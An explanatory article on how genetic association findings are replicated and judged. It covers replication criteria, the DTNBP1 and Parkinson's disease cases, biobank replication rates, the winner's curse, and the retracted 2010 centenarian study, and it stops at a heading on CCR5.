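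Researchers can check variants against a related trait that has been measured in more people. Eleven of the 25 variants that Verweij and colleagues found were closely correlated with variants already linked to resting heart rate or its variability. Findings about resting heart rate are much easier to replicate than findings about the heart's response to exercise. *Genetic insights into resting heart rate and its role in cardiovascular disease* (2023) compared UK Biobank with 99 other cohorts, which totaled up to 351,158 people, and found consistent support in both for 332 of 352 regions. *Causal associations between cardiorespiratory fitness and type 2 diabetes* (2023) used resting heart rate as a proxy for fitness because UK Biobank had measured fitness in far fewer people.

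But data on a related trait offer the least support for findings specific to the trait under study, where a team most needs it. Ramírez and colleagues found eight regions associated with the response to exercise or the recovery from it but not with resting heart rate, so data on resting heart rate cannot confirm them. Some teams compare overall genetic patterns instead of single variants. *The genetic architecture of postoperative delirium after major surgery* (2026) used FinnGen to estimate genetic correlations between delirium and other conditions. Such correlations can show that the results as a whole make sense, but they don't confirm any one variant.

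**Laboratory evidence.** An experiment that alters a gene in cells or animals gives stronger evidence than a database search, particularly if the researchers predict the result in advance. It can also show how the gene works, which more cohorts cannot. But it usually tests the gene rather than the association, and few teams do one. Patel and colleagues found almost no experimental follow-up of the associations they reviewed.

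A team without an independent cohort can publish its findings as preliminary. Ramírez and colleagues wrote that the 17 associations without formal replication still needed it in an independent data set. Verweij and colleagues put their results for every variant online, so that anyone who later acquires suitable data can test them. This takes little effort and keeps a possibly true finding available, but readers have to notice that the finding is preliminary, and somebody has to test it. In some areas, few teams attempt replication. *Exploring beyond diagnoses in electronic health records to improve discovery* (Wan, Grabowska and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 291 studies from 2010 to 2023 that each tested a variant or other exposure against a wide range of conditions in medical records. Of these, 69.4% included no replication, even though the review counted comparisons between ancestry groups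 within a study as replication, as well as tests in separate cohorts.

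## Deciding whether a finding has replicated

Researchers can disagree about whether a finding has replicated, even after a second team has tested it in new participants. The usual criteria come from the working group's 2007 paper, *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, and seven questions cover most of them.

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Did the second study test the same variant, or one almost perfectly correlated with it? | A gene contains many SNPs, and each one tested is another chance of a false positive |
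| Does the same allele go with higher risk? | Chance favors either allele equally, so this requirement halves the false positives |
| Is the trait the same? | Otherwise a team can redefine the trait until something becomes significant |
| Did the team first use the original genetic model? | Each additional model is another test |
| Is the population similar? | Linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies differ between populations |
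| Was the sample large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect? | A small study will often miss a real effect |
| Did the researchers report every known attempt, including failures? | One success means little if several other attempts failed |

A genetic model describes how risk depends on the number of copies of an allele. Each copy may add to the risk, one copy may raise it as much as two, or only two copies may raise it.

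Geneticists measure the correlation between two variants by r<sup>2</sup>, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each predicts the other exactly). The working group wanted r<sup>2</sup> close to 1 because a poor proxy reduces statistical power. Maraganore, de Andrade and colleagues (2005) explain in *High-Resolution Whole-Genome Association Study of Parkinson Disease* that testing a proxy in N people gives the same power as testing the variant itself in N × r<sup>2</sup> people. *Imputation and Reanalysis of ExomeChip Data* describes an association with Parkinson's disease that failed to replicate through a proxy with an r<sup>2</sup> of 0.49, which roughly halved the effective sample. When researchers inferred the original SNP in the same data, the association replicated with a P-value of 0.031, but one of the 22 associations that had replicated in the earlier analysis no longer did.

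The working group also wanted the second effect to be similar in size to the first. This is the hardest criterion to apply, because the winner's curse makes most first estimates too large.

### DTNBP1 and schizophrenia

The link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia is an example of researchers accepting any association in the same gene as a replication. Several European teams reported the link using different sets of SNPs. A study of Irish families reported it first, in 2002, and five further studies then reported confirmation.

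In *Analysis of high-resolution HapMap of DTNBP1 (Dysbindin) suggests no consistency* (2006), Mutsuddi, Morris and colleagues compared the results by genotyping a reference sample of people of European descent at every SNP the six studies had implicated. This let them identify which haplotype (a combination of alleles inherited together) each study had associated with schizophrenia. None of the five follow-up studies had implicated the same haplotype as the original study.

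Mutsuddi and colleagues found similar haplotypes, at similar frequencies, in all six populations, which makes it less likely that the same causal variant was on different haplotypes in different populations. Alternatively, DTNBP1 could contain several risk variants. Chanock, Jaquish and colleagues called this a strong possibility in *Replication*, a set of slides on the working group's criteria. The group was more cautious in its published paper, calling it plausible but hard to conclude from studies that had not consistently tested the same SNPs. Even if there are several risk variants, each one needs its own replication.

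*Spurious Genetic Associations* (Sullivan, 2007) used simulations to show how such a literature can arise by chance. Sullivan generated realistic data for 10 SNPs in COMT, another popular candidate gene, and analyzed them as researchers typically would. Such studies were highly likely to produce at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold, and the pattern of results often looked "compelling". He concluded that false findings will spread through the literature unless researchers define replication precisely, as an association between the same SNPs and the same trait in the same direction.

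A simpler calculation, which treats all the tests as independent, gives an idea of how much the definition matters. Suppose an association is false and other teams try to replicate it at the 0.05 threshold:

| What counts as a replication | Chance in one study | Chance in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same SNP, same direction | 2.5% | 12% |
| Same SNP, either direction | 5% | 23% |
| Any of 10 SNPs, either direction | 40% | 92% |
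| Any of 10 SNPs, either of two traits, either direction | 64% | 99% |

SNPs in one gene are usually correlated, so the real figures for the last two rows would be lower.

According to *Schizophrenia genomics and proteomics*, 18 of 44 studies of DTNBP1 up to April 2008 reported an association with schizophrenia. If there were no real effect, we would expect about two positive studies if every team had tested one SNP, and about 18 if every team had tested ten independent SNPs. The exact match is a coincidence, since teams tested different numbers of SNPs, but the calculation shows that 18 positive studies are not much evidence by themselves.

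Studies of other populations were inconclusive. *Identifying potential risk haplotypes for schizophrenia at DTNBP1* (2005) found support for the gene in Chinese data, but again with different haplotypes from the original, and did not replicate the finding in its Scottish sample. *Association of DTNBP1 With Schizophrenia* (2020) tested 14 SNPs in 528 Chinese patients and 528 controls, then 10 SNPs in a further 1,031 patients and 621 controls. One SNP had a P-value of 0.03, which was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

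*Developmental Genes and Regulatory Proteins, Domains of Cognitive Impairment* (2020) acknowledges that DTNBP1 has not been prominent in genome-wide studies, but argues that these studies focus on diagnosis and symptom severity and so neglect genes that affect cognition in people with schizophrenia. This may be true, but it is a hypothesis about a different trait, cognition, so earlier associations with the diagnosis don't count as replications of it.

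### Reading a failed replication

A replication can fail because the original finding was false, or because the second study had too little power, sampled a population with different linkage disequilibrium, or defined the trait differently. The follow-up to the first genome-wide scan for Parkinson's disease was thorough enough to test each of these explanations.

Maraganore and colleagues tested 198,345 SNPs in 443 pairs of siblings, one with Parkinson's disease and one without. They found 1,862 SNPs with P below 0.01, slightly fewer than the 1,983 that chance would produce. They then obtained usable data on 1,793 of these SNPs in 332 patients and 332 unrelated controls, and 26 again had P below 0.01. Of the 26, 11 had effects in the same direction both times, and the team called these "replicated SNPs". The other 15 had effects in opposite directions. Among 1,793 SNPs, chance would produce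 about nine with P below 0.01 and an effect in the same direction as before.

The team acknowledged that none of its results survived a Bonferroni correction. It gave some weight to biology, since the SNP with the lowest P-value was in SEMA5A, a gene involved in the growth and death of neurons. The team argued that this finding supported work on drugs that target this family of proteins. It also highlighted two SNPs in a region that family studies had already linked to the disease, which brought the total to 13.

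Several small studies largely failed to confirm these associations, but a meta-analysis that included the original data could not exclude all of them. The Michael J. Fox Foundation, which had funded the scan, then organized a much larger test. *Lack of replication of thirteen single-nucleotide polymorphisms implicated in Parkinson's disease* (Elbaz, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) pooled data on 5,526 patients and 6,682 controls from 14 teams. These teams did not include the original investigators, so that the two studies would be independent. The first 11 SNPs originally had odds ratios between 1.38 and 2.01. In the new data, the odds ratios for all 13 were between 0.92 and 1.07, and none was significant in the main analysis.

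Low power cannot explain this result, because the confidence intervals excluded any odds ratio below 0.84 or above 1.18. Linkage disequilibrium cannot explain it either, because the teams tested the original SNPs instead of proxies, and the results were much the same in white, non-Hispanic participants alone, whose ancestry resembled that of the original sample. The teams used six sets of diagnostic criteria and their results varied little, so the definition of the disease is also an unlikely explanation. Elbaz and colleagues noted that interactions with the environment could still hide a genetic effect, but the simplest explanation is that the 13 associations were false.

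Deciding whether a finding has replicated requires checking the direction of the effect as well as the P-value. Among people with a family history of Parkinson's disease, one SNP had a P-value of 0.0007, which was significant after correction for the number of subgroup tests. But its odds ratio was 0.67, in the opposite direction from the 1.71 reported in the original study. The team that contributed 44% of the familial cases found an odds ratio of 1.02, so the result probably came from very small groups in the other teams' samples.

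Parkinson's disease does have common risk variants, although these 13 SNPs failed to replicate. *Genome-wide association study confirms SNPs in SNCA and the MAPT region* (2010) pooled three scans, totaling 1,752 cases and 1,745 controls, and confirmed associations in two other places in the genome. The original scan had been too small to find them reliably. Its first stage could detect odds ratios of about 1.34 or more at P below 0.01, and later studies estimated the SNCA variant's odds ratio at about 1.3.

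How much a failure should count depends on the power of the study that failed. By the same reasoning as the posterior-odds formula, a failed replication multiplies the odds that an association is real by

(1 − power) / (1 − threshold)

If an association fails to replicate at a threshold of 0.05, the odds that it is real fall by a factor of 9.5 when the study had 90% power, but by a factor of only 1.4 when it had 30% power. Odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of an association would still be about 105 to 1 after a failure at 90% power.

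Liu and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that even replicated findings are often false. They calculate that an association that replicates in three of four follow-up studies, each with 90% power, has only a 31% chance of being true. However, they use a threshold of 0.05 for the initial genome-wide scan as well as for the follow-ups. If the initial result had passed a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, the association would be extremely unlikely to be a chance finding given the same follow-up results.

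The working group said that a convincing negative study must meet the same standards as a positive one, use a population of comparable genetic structure, and have enough power to detect the proposed effect.

### Testing people of another ancestry

Bush and Moore recommend replicating a finding in the original population first and then testing it in others. The order matters because success in a different population strengthens the evidence more than failure there weakens it.

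Replicating a finding in a different population adds more evidence than replicating it in the same one, partly because two populations are unlikely to share the same biases. Population stratification, for example, probably won't produce the same false association on another continent. Two studies of the same population are also less independent than they look. *Windfalls and pitfalls* points out that their participants probably share some recent ancestors. A misleading correlation between variants inherited from those ancestors could therefore appear in both studies.

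A true association can fail to replicate because linkage disequilibrium differs between the two populations or because the allele is rarer in the second. A study with 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls has about 97% power at the 0.05 threshold to detect an odds ratio of 1.2 if the allele has a frequency of 30%, but only about 31% power if the frequency is 3%.

HealthDay's *Genetic Variants Associated With Parkinson's Disease* reports on a scan of 1,713 white patients and 3,978 controls that found strong signals at SNCA and MAPT. When the researchers compared their results with a Japanese scan, SNCA replicated and MAPT did not. MAPT's failure to replicate there is unsurprising because one of the two main forms of the MAPT region is very rare in East Asia. Rejecting MAPT would have been a mistake, since it has replicated well in people of European descent.

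Researchers can also learn from a failure of this kind. Some variants in TCF7L2, a gene with a well-established effect on type 2 diabetes, showed different associations in West African and East Asian samples than in Europeans, and researchers used the differences to narrow down the location of the causal variant. When the original SNP fails to replicate but a neighboring one shows an association, the working group wanted the team to measure linkage disequilibrium in both populations and show that it explains both results before counting the new association as a replication.

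### Three decision rules compared

Even when a replication study is well designed, whether a finding counts as replicated can depend on the rule that researchers use. For example, rs7723605, one of the 13 Parkinson's SNPs, had an original odds ratio of 1.78 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.35). Elbaz and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.16, P = 0.049) in one analysis, which assumed that the effect was the same in every group of participants.

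| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| P below 0.05 in the same direction | rs7723605 replicated, barely |
| Overlapping confidence intervals | rs7723605 did not replicate, since the new interval ends at 1.16 and the old one starts at 1.35 |
| Observed against expected number of replications | The set of 13 did not replicate, since at most one SNP succeeded and nearly all should have |

The first rule is the most common, but it ignores the size of the effect, and an odds ratio of 1.08 is a much smaller effect than one of 1.78. The result also lost significance when the researchers allowed the effect to vary between groups, and it never met the significance threshold of 0.004 that corrects for testing 13 SNPs.

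Requiring every study to reach P < 0.05 is too strict, because it can reject a real association. Chanock and colleagues show results for a prostate cancer SNP in an initial study and four follow-up cohorts. In the smallest cohort, with 459 cases and 455 controls, the P-value was 0.12. But the risk allele had a frequency of 56% in cases and 51% in controls, similar to the frequencies in the other cohorts, and the combined P-value was 9.4 × 10<sup>-13</sup>. With four cohorts of these sizes, the chance that at least one would miss the 0.05 threshold was more than 40%.

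Comparing confidence intervals accounts for effect size, but small replication studies pass too easily because their wide intervals overlap with the original even when the estimates differ greatly. The comparison can also reject a true association if the winner's curse greatly inflated the first estimate. A variation checks whether the new interval contains the published odds ratio. *Web-Based Genome-Wide Association Study Identifies Two Novel Loci*, a study of Parkinson's disease among customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, retested 42 earlier associations. Besides a well-known mutation in the gene LRRK2, 19 had P below 0.05 in the right direction, and for 17 of these the new interval contained the published odds ratio. One of the two exceptions relied on a proxy with an r<sup>2</sup> of only 0.16, which would have weakened the estimate.

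Counting replications works only for a set of findings, but it can allow for both low power and inflated estimates. The confidence intervals that Elbaz and colleagues published imply that if all 13 SNPs had a true odds ratio of 1.2, about 13 should have replicated at the 0.05 threshold. The expected number falls to about nine if the true odds ratio was 1.1, and to 0.3 if there was no effect. At most one replicated, so the original associations would look false even if the first study had severely exaggerated them.

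The same count supports the 23andMe results, since chance would produce only about one success in the right direction among 42 associations, but it does not identify which of the 19 successes are real. Researchers can also use it to avoid reading too much into a single success. Li, Rowland and colleagues (2008), in *Neither Replication nor Simulation Supports a Role for the Axon Guidance Pathway*, tested a proposed panel of 23 Parkinson's risk SNPs in two sets of participants. One SNP had a P-value of 0.03 in one set, but chance alone should produce about two P-values below 0.05 across the 46 tests.

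A replication rate also depends on what a team counts as a discovery. *Unravelling the molecular mechanisms causal to type 2 diabetes across global populations* (2026) reports its rate under five definitions. The loosest includes every gene tested, and the strictest includes only genes that pass a false-discovery threshold and several further checks.

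## How often genome-wide findings replicate

About 75% to 95% of genome-wide findings replicate when the second study is large enough to detect them, a far higher rate than for candidate-gene findings. But published replication rates range from 6% to almost 100%. Differences in the size of the second study, the definition of replication and the quality of the trait data probably explain more of this range than false discoveries do.

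### Earlier findings retested in UK Biobank

O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, looked for traits with two independent genome-wide studies, an earlier one without UK Biobank data and a later one using only UK Biobank. They required European ancestry and more than 50 significant variants in the earlier study, and found only nine such traits. The earlier studies of these traits found 6,289 variants with P below 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis counted a variant as replicated if it passed the same threshold in UK Biobank with an effect in the same direction.

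| Trait | Significant in the earlier study | Replicated in UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 549 | 99.6% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 110 | 97.3% |
| Hip circumference | 1,083 | 96.3% |
| Body mass index | 1,835 | 95.7% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 87 | 95.4% |
| Coronary artery disease | 159 | 93.7% |
| Waist circumference | 937 | 88.3% |
| Asthma | 889 | 55.6% |
| Eczema | 640 | 52.7% |
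| All nine | 6,289 | 85.0% |

The replication rate was 94.8% for quantitative traits and 58.1% for diseases. Asthma and eczema account for the low disease rate, since findings for coronary artery disease replicated about as often as those for quantitative traits. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that medical records identify conditions like asthma and eczema imprecisely, and that some of the UK Biobank analyses had too little power. When they relaxed the replication threshold to 0.05 divided by the number of variants tested, the rate rose for every trait, and most for the diseases, which suggests that low power was at least part of the problem.

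Variants with stronger evidence at discovery replicated more often. The replication rate was 72% for those with P-values between 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, and 94% for those below 5 × 10<sup>-11</sup>. Nearly all variants with an odds ratio of 1.2 or more replicated.

The overall rate of 85% could be too low, because many real associations will fail a test that requires P below 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> twice. It could also be too high, because O’Sullivan and Ioannidis did not remove correlated variants. A region with a strong effect can contribute hundreds of significant variants, while a region that barely passes contributes a few, so the associations most likely to replicate are overrepresented in the count.

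The changes in effect size are harder to interpret. Among variants that replicated, effects on diseases were 18% smaller in UK Biobank, as expected from the winner's curse, but effects on quantitative traits were 12% larger. The winner's curse cannot explain an increase, so the studies may have measured or scaled the traits differently. The decrease for diseases was only 13.6% when variants that failed to replicate were included, although one would expect including them to make it larger. These percentages come from regressing the new odds ratios on the old ones, which seems to be a crude measure of shrinkage.

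### Why two biobanks can share few significant variants

Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues (2024) reported a much lower figure in *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*. They compared UK Biobank with FinnGen on 679 traits and counted 37,148 lead variants, each representing an associated region. Of these, 3,528 (9.5%) were lead variants in both biobanks.

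The share of variants that were lead variants in both UK Biobank and FinnGen is not a replication rate, because 12,955 of the 37,148 variants were lead variants only when the two biobanks were pooled and so could not have counted as shared. Of the 8,207 lead variants in UK Biobank, 43% were also lead variants in FinnGen. Even this percentage underestimates replication, because linkage disequilibrium can make different variants the strongest signal for the same region in two populations.

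Tkachenko and colleagues also ran a proper replication test. They kept one variant from each correlated group and looked it up in the other biobank, using a threshold corrected for the number of variants tested. This time 6,577 replicated and 9,230 did not, a rate of 42%. The direction of the test mattered a great deal:

| Found in | Tested in | Replicated | Did not replicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
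| UK Biobank | FinnGen | 2,966 | 1,403 | 68% |
| FinnGen | UK Biobank | 4,074 | 7,960 | 34% |

FinnGen has more cases of many of these diseases, so it can detect associations that UK Biobank cannot. Finns also descend from a small founding population, which made some alleles much more common in Finland than elsewhere. Among the variants that failed to replicate, 23% were more than twice as common in one biobank as in the other, compared with 10% of those that replicated.

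Overlap in significance is a poor measure of replication. If a study discovers many real associations with an expected z-score of 4.5, only 17% of them will reach 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> again in a second study of the same size, although more than 99% will have P below 0.05 in the same direction.

Tkachenko and colleagues linked a variant near the gene EYA4 to Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear. Its estimated effect was almost the same in UK Biobank (−0.15) and FinnGen (−0.17), but the P-value was 0.016 in UK Biobank and 2.9 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in FinnGen. A list of variants significant at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> would therefore include it if the list were based on FinnGen, but not if it were based on UK Biobank.

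The choice of threshold can also change the apparent replication rate within one small study. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (2025) took 17 variants found in 37,067 people and retested them in another 4,273. All 17 effects were in the original direction, and the old and new estimates had a correlation of 0.986. Despite this agreement, the number of variants that replicated fell from 15 at P below 0.05 to eight after correction for multiple testing, and to two at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>.

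### Comparing replication with what power predicts

A fairer test compares the number of findings that replicate with the number that should, given the size of the second sample. Palmer and Pe'er did this in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*. They collected 332 papers on quantitative traits whose researchers had tried to replicate their findings, usually in the same paper. Only 100 gave enough information to analyze. In those 100, researchers had selected 1,652 independent regions for replication, using a threshold specific to each paper.

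At the 0.05 threshold, 793 regions (48%) replicated, whereas 1,498 would have been expected to replicate if the discovery estimates had been accurate. When Palmer and Pe'er used conditional likelihood to correct the estimates for the winner's curse, the expected number fell to 888. The winner's curse therefore accounted for 610 of the 705 missing replications.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from reporting and ancestry. In 13 papers, the discovery and replication samples came from people of different continental ancestries. Another 48 papers gave a single sample size for all variants, although some variants had data from only some of the participants, which overstated the papers' power. The other 39 papers had neither problem. Of their 707 regions, 457 replicated, and the corrected estimates had predicted 458. When Palmer and Pe'er deliberately used overstated sample sizes for these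 39 papers, the predictions no longer matched the results.

The match is reassuring, but it does not show that all 707 associations were real. Conditional likelihood shrinks the estimated effects of associations that barely passed the threshold almost to zero, so its predictions already allow for many failures to replicate. *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies* (2018) notes that such corrections overcorrect, especially in small samples. If that happened here, more than 458 regions should have replicated, and the exact agreement is partly due to chance.

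Selective publication may also have affected the data. Papers in high-impact journals, especially *Nature Genetics*, replicated more findings than their statistical power could explain, and papers in less prominent journals replicated fewer. The analysis also includes replications by the original teams, which could succeed more often than replications by outsiders.

### Larger and more recent comparisons

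Lisa Bastarache, Josh Peterson and colleagues built a standard set of findings for biobanks to test. *The phenotype-genotype reference map* (2023) contains 5,879 associations from 523 genome-wide papers, with diseases coded the same way for every biobank. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) reports replication rates from 76% to 85% across several biobanks. VUMC News (2023) reports that the replication rate fell sharply when the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. A low rate can therefore indicate bad disease records even when the original associations are true.

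*Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* (2026) used this map to test two sets of medical records from All of Us. In records supplied by health care providers, 2,940 of 5,469 associations (53.8%) replicated, compared with 208 of 3,565 (5.8%) in a smaller set that patients had shared themselves. Both groups of associations came from the same list, so the difference mostly reflects the statistical power of the two data sets.

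Other recent studies fit the same pattern:

- *Ratio-Driven Lipoprotein Mapping Refines Genetic Pathways of Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) considered associations with at least 80% power to replicate in an ethnically diverse sample. For lipoprotein measurements, 140 of 163 (86%) replicated, and for ratios between them, 185 of 228 (81%). Earlier studies had already linked these regions to blood fats, which made the test easier.
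- *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) retested UK Biobank findings on body size and shape in All of Us. At P below 0.05, 47 of 53 common variants (89%) replicated, as did 90 of 119 rarer ones (76%). None of the seven variants with ten or fewer copies in UK Biobank replicated.
- *Genome-wide association study and polygenic risk prediction of hypothyroidism* (2025) retested 176 new regions in Estonian and Icelandic data. Only 35 passed a corrected threshold and 110 had P below 0.05, but 163 had effects in the original direction. Chance would give about 88.

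The hypothyroidism result shows why newer findings can look less reliable than older ones. Earlier studies had already found the variants with larger effects. The newly found variants have odds ratios as small as 1.03, so even a replication sample with 34,835 cases is too small to replicate many of them.

Findings for vaguely defined traits replicate less often. In *Large-scale genome-wide analyses with proteomics integration reveal novel loci* (2025), a study of frailty, 14 of 36 lead variants had P below 0.05 in UK Biobank. Pooling UK Biobank with the discovery data raised the figure to 35 of 36, but this joint analysis does not count as replication because it includes the discovery data.

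### Educational attainment

Behavioral traits are a harder test, because individual variants have very small effects and ancestry is often correlated with upbringing. In 2013, a genome-wide study of over 100,000 people found three variants associated with educational attainment. Each explained about 0.02% of the variation, with a difference of about one month of schooling per allele.

*Replicability and Robustness of Genome-Wide-Association Studies for Behavioral Traits* (Rietveld, Conley and colleagues, 2014) retested the three variants in 34,428 customers of 23andMe. All three had effects in the original direction with P below 0.05, for both years of schooling and college completion. The sample gave 75% power for each variant, so even if all three associations were real, the chance that all would replicate was about 42%. If none were real, the chance would have been about 1 in 64,000 for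 each measure. One estimate fell from 0.106 years of schooling per allele to 0.058, which is consistent with the winner's curse.

To check for population stratification, Rietveld and colleagues added up the estimated effects of many variants to give each person a polygenic score. In 395 families, the sibling with the higher score tended to have more schooling. Siblings have the same ancestry, so stratification is unlikely to explain most of the score's predictive power, but it could still explain part of an individual variant's association. Testing a single variant within families would take about 47,000 sibling pairs.

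Larger studies then found many more variants. *The Genome-Wide Study of Human Social Behavior and Its Application in Sociology* describes one study of nearly 300,000 people that found 74, and another of 1.1 million that found 1,274. Findings from UK Biobank agreed fairly well with earlier data. In *Genome-wide association study of cognitive functions and educational attainment in UK Biobank* (2016), 326 of the significant SNPs were available in an earlier study of years of schooling. Of these, 240 had P below 0.05 in the earlier study, although many of the SNPs were correlated.

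### Which reform deserves the credit

Geneticists adopted strict thresholds, large samples, standard methods and routine replication at about the same time, so comparing results from before and after these changes cannot separate their effects. But the posterior-odds formula can separate their effects on errors due to chance. The calculation assumes an allele with a frequency of 30% and an odds ratio of 1.2, and prior odds of an association of 1 to 10,000. The last column adds a successful replication at the 0.05 threshold in a sample of the same size.

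| Cases and controls | Discovery threshold | Chance of discovery | Odds that a discovery is real | Odds after replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of each | 0.05 | 77% | 1 to 650 | 1 to 42 |
| 10,000 of each | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 1 to 500 | 1 to 25 |
| 1,000 of each | 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0.3% | 6 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 10,000 of each | 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 99.9% | 2,000 to 1 | 40,000 to 1 |

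Genome-wide discoveries are believable because the significance threshold is strict, and large samples make it possible to find associations that meet it. With a threshold of 0.05, a sample ten times larger would hardly improve the odds that a discovery is real.

Geneticists often credit the success of genome-wide studies mainly to sample size. Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon (2019), in *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete*, call statistical power "the critical element for success" in psychiatric genetics. They report that the P-value for the strongest common-variant association with schizophrenia fell from 4.8 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in about 7,000 people to 3.5 × 10<sup>-31</sup> in about 150,000. Rietveld and colleagues also list sample size first. They add that requiring a biological hypothesis constrained researchers less than it seemed to,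 because most genes are active in the brain and researchers could nearly always explain a link to behavior afterwards. Large samples explain why geneticists now find so many associations, but the strict significance threshold forced teams to collect them.

The replication requirement probably did less to make common-variant findings accurate than the strict significance threshold did. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis selected variants by their discovery P-values, whether or not the original teams had replicated them, and 94.8% of those for quantitative traits passed 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> again. A replication requirement could therefore have removed few false findings from that group. Asking for replication also did not make candidate-gene research reliable, because one successful replication is weak evidence when the discovery threshold was lenient.

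Replication is more useful when the evidence at discovery is weaker, because the discovery data are then a poorer guide to which findings to believe. *Leveraging molecular-QTL co-association to predict novel disease-associated genetic loci* (2025) used a neural network to propose new disease associations from UK Biobank data. Of the 103 proposed associations that could be tested in a second biobank, FinnGen, 40 (39%) replicated, compared with 729 of 1,212 associations (60%) that had reached genome-wide significance in UK Biobank.

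Standard methods also help findings replicate, because strict thresholds and large samples don't remove bias. Rietveld and colleagues tested a variant that affects lactose tolerance and differs in frequency between people of different ancestries, and it appeared to be associated with education. The association remained after they adjusted for participants' self-reported race, the usual precaution in candidate-gene studies, but disappeared after they adjusted for principal components, which summarize ancestry using variants across the genome.

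The conventional threshold can also be too lenient when researchers test many traits. In *Widespread recessive effects on common diseases*, Heng, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied 898 diseases in 44,190 British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, looking for recessive effects, which appear only in people with two copies of an allele. The researchers found 185 associated regions at the conventional threshold of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. Of the 133 they could test in FinnGen, they expected 129 to replicate at P below 0.05, but only 30 did. They concluded that the threshold was too lenient for so many diseases. Sixteen associations remained at a threshold of 5.4 × 10<sup>-12</sup>, which corrects for every test. Seven of these replicated, although 13 of the 16 were in one part of chromosome 11.

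The number of diseases tested can explain only some of the failures, because a million independent tests for each of 898 diseases should produce only about 45 false positives in total at 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. Differences in ancestry and in how the two biobanks defined diseases probably contributed, and the small number of people with two copies of the rarer alleles may have contributed too.

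## Errors that survive replication

A replicated association can still be false. Kraft and colleagues give two main reasons for repeating a genome-wide study in new people, which are to rule out chance and bias. Repeating the study is a good way to rule out chance, because a fluke in one group is unlikely to recur in another. It exposes a bias only if the second study doesn't share it. Kraft and colleagues write that replication "may not eliminate spurious associations due to biases shared by many studies".

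Suppose an allele is unrelated to a disease and makes up 30% of the gene copies in both cases and controls. A team tests its cases with one chip and its controls with another, and the cases' chip misreads 5% of the copies of the other allele as this one. The allele's apparent frequency in cases rises to 33.5%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.18, a typical effect for a common variant. With 10,000 cases and 10,000 controls, the P-value is about 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup>. A second team that uses the two chips in the same way will find the same false association.

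A successful replication adds little evidence if both studies share a bias that could have produced the association. By the posterior-odds formula, a success at a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power multiplies the odds that an association is real by 16 if chance is the only alternative explanation. If the alternative is a shared bias, a false association is about as likely to replicate as a true one, so a success leaves the odds about the same.

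A replication should therefore test exactly the same hypothesis but differ in other respects. Kraft and colleagues argue that the unavoidable differences between studies make a replicated association more credible. Three well-known errors show which differences matter.

### Centenarians and a faulty chip

In July 2010, *Science* published a genome-wide study of people who had lived to about 100. The researchers, led by Paola Sebastiani and Thomas Perls of Boston University, compared 801 very old people from New England with 926 controls. They identified 70 SNPs that they considered genome-wide significant, and 33 of these replicated in another 254 very old people and 341 controls. A model that combined 150 SNPs classified about 77% of the people in the replication sample correctly.

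The two samples were less independent than they seemed. Most of the discovery controls and all the replication controls came from a database run by Illumina, which made the chips. The blog post *What's wrong with these genotypes?* quotes the geneticist David Goldstein as saying that "different chips have their own little problems" with particular variants. If a team uses one chip for cases and another for controls, a variant that the two chips read differently will appear to be associated with the trait.

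The researchers had checked for errors of this kind by repeating the analysis with 867 controls from a study of Parkinson's disease, and all the associations held. They also compared their three sources of controls and saw no sign of differences between laboratories. But if the chip had misread the centenarians' DNA, neither check would have revealed it, because the first reused the same centenarian data and the second looked only at controls.

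The results did contain a warning sign. A real association usually appears at several neighboring SNPs because of linkage disequilibrium, whereas a faulty probe affects only the SNP it reads. A geneticist at University College London, commenting on the research site Alzforum, counted only six SNPs that passed the generally accepted threshold and found no supporting association at the SNPs near any of them.

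The researchers retracted the paper in July 2011. In their notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011), they blamed technical errors in the Illumina 610 chip and inadequate quality control. An independent laboratory had removed the doubtful SNPs, and the team had validated the remaining data with a different technology. *Science* found no misconduct, but after peer review it declined to publish the corrected version, saying that its standards for genome-wide studies included a reliable replication sample with results comparable to the original ones.

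Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues published the corrected analysis in another journal in 2012, under the same title as the retracted paper, *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Genome-wide significant SNPs | 70 | 1 |
| Of these, replicated | 33 | 1 |
| SNPs in the predictive model | 150 | 281 |
| People classified correctly in the replication sample | 77% | 59% |

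The new model's sensitivity and specificity were both 89% in the discovery sample, but its accuracy in new people was only slightly better than chance. It did better with the oldest people, identifying 85% of those who had died after the age of 105. The one significant SNP is a proxy for variants in APOE, which earlier studies had linked to lifespan.

### CCR5 and length of life

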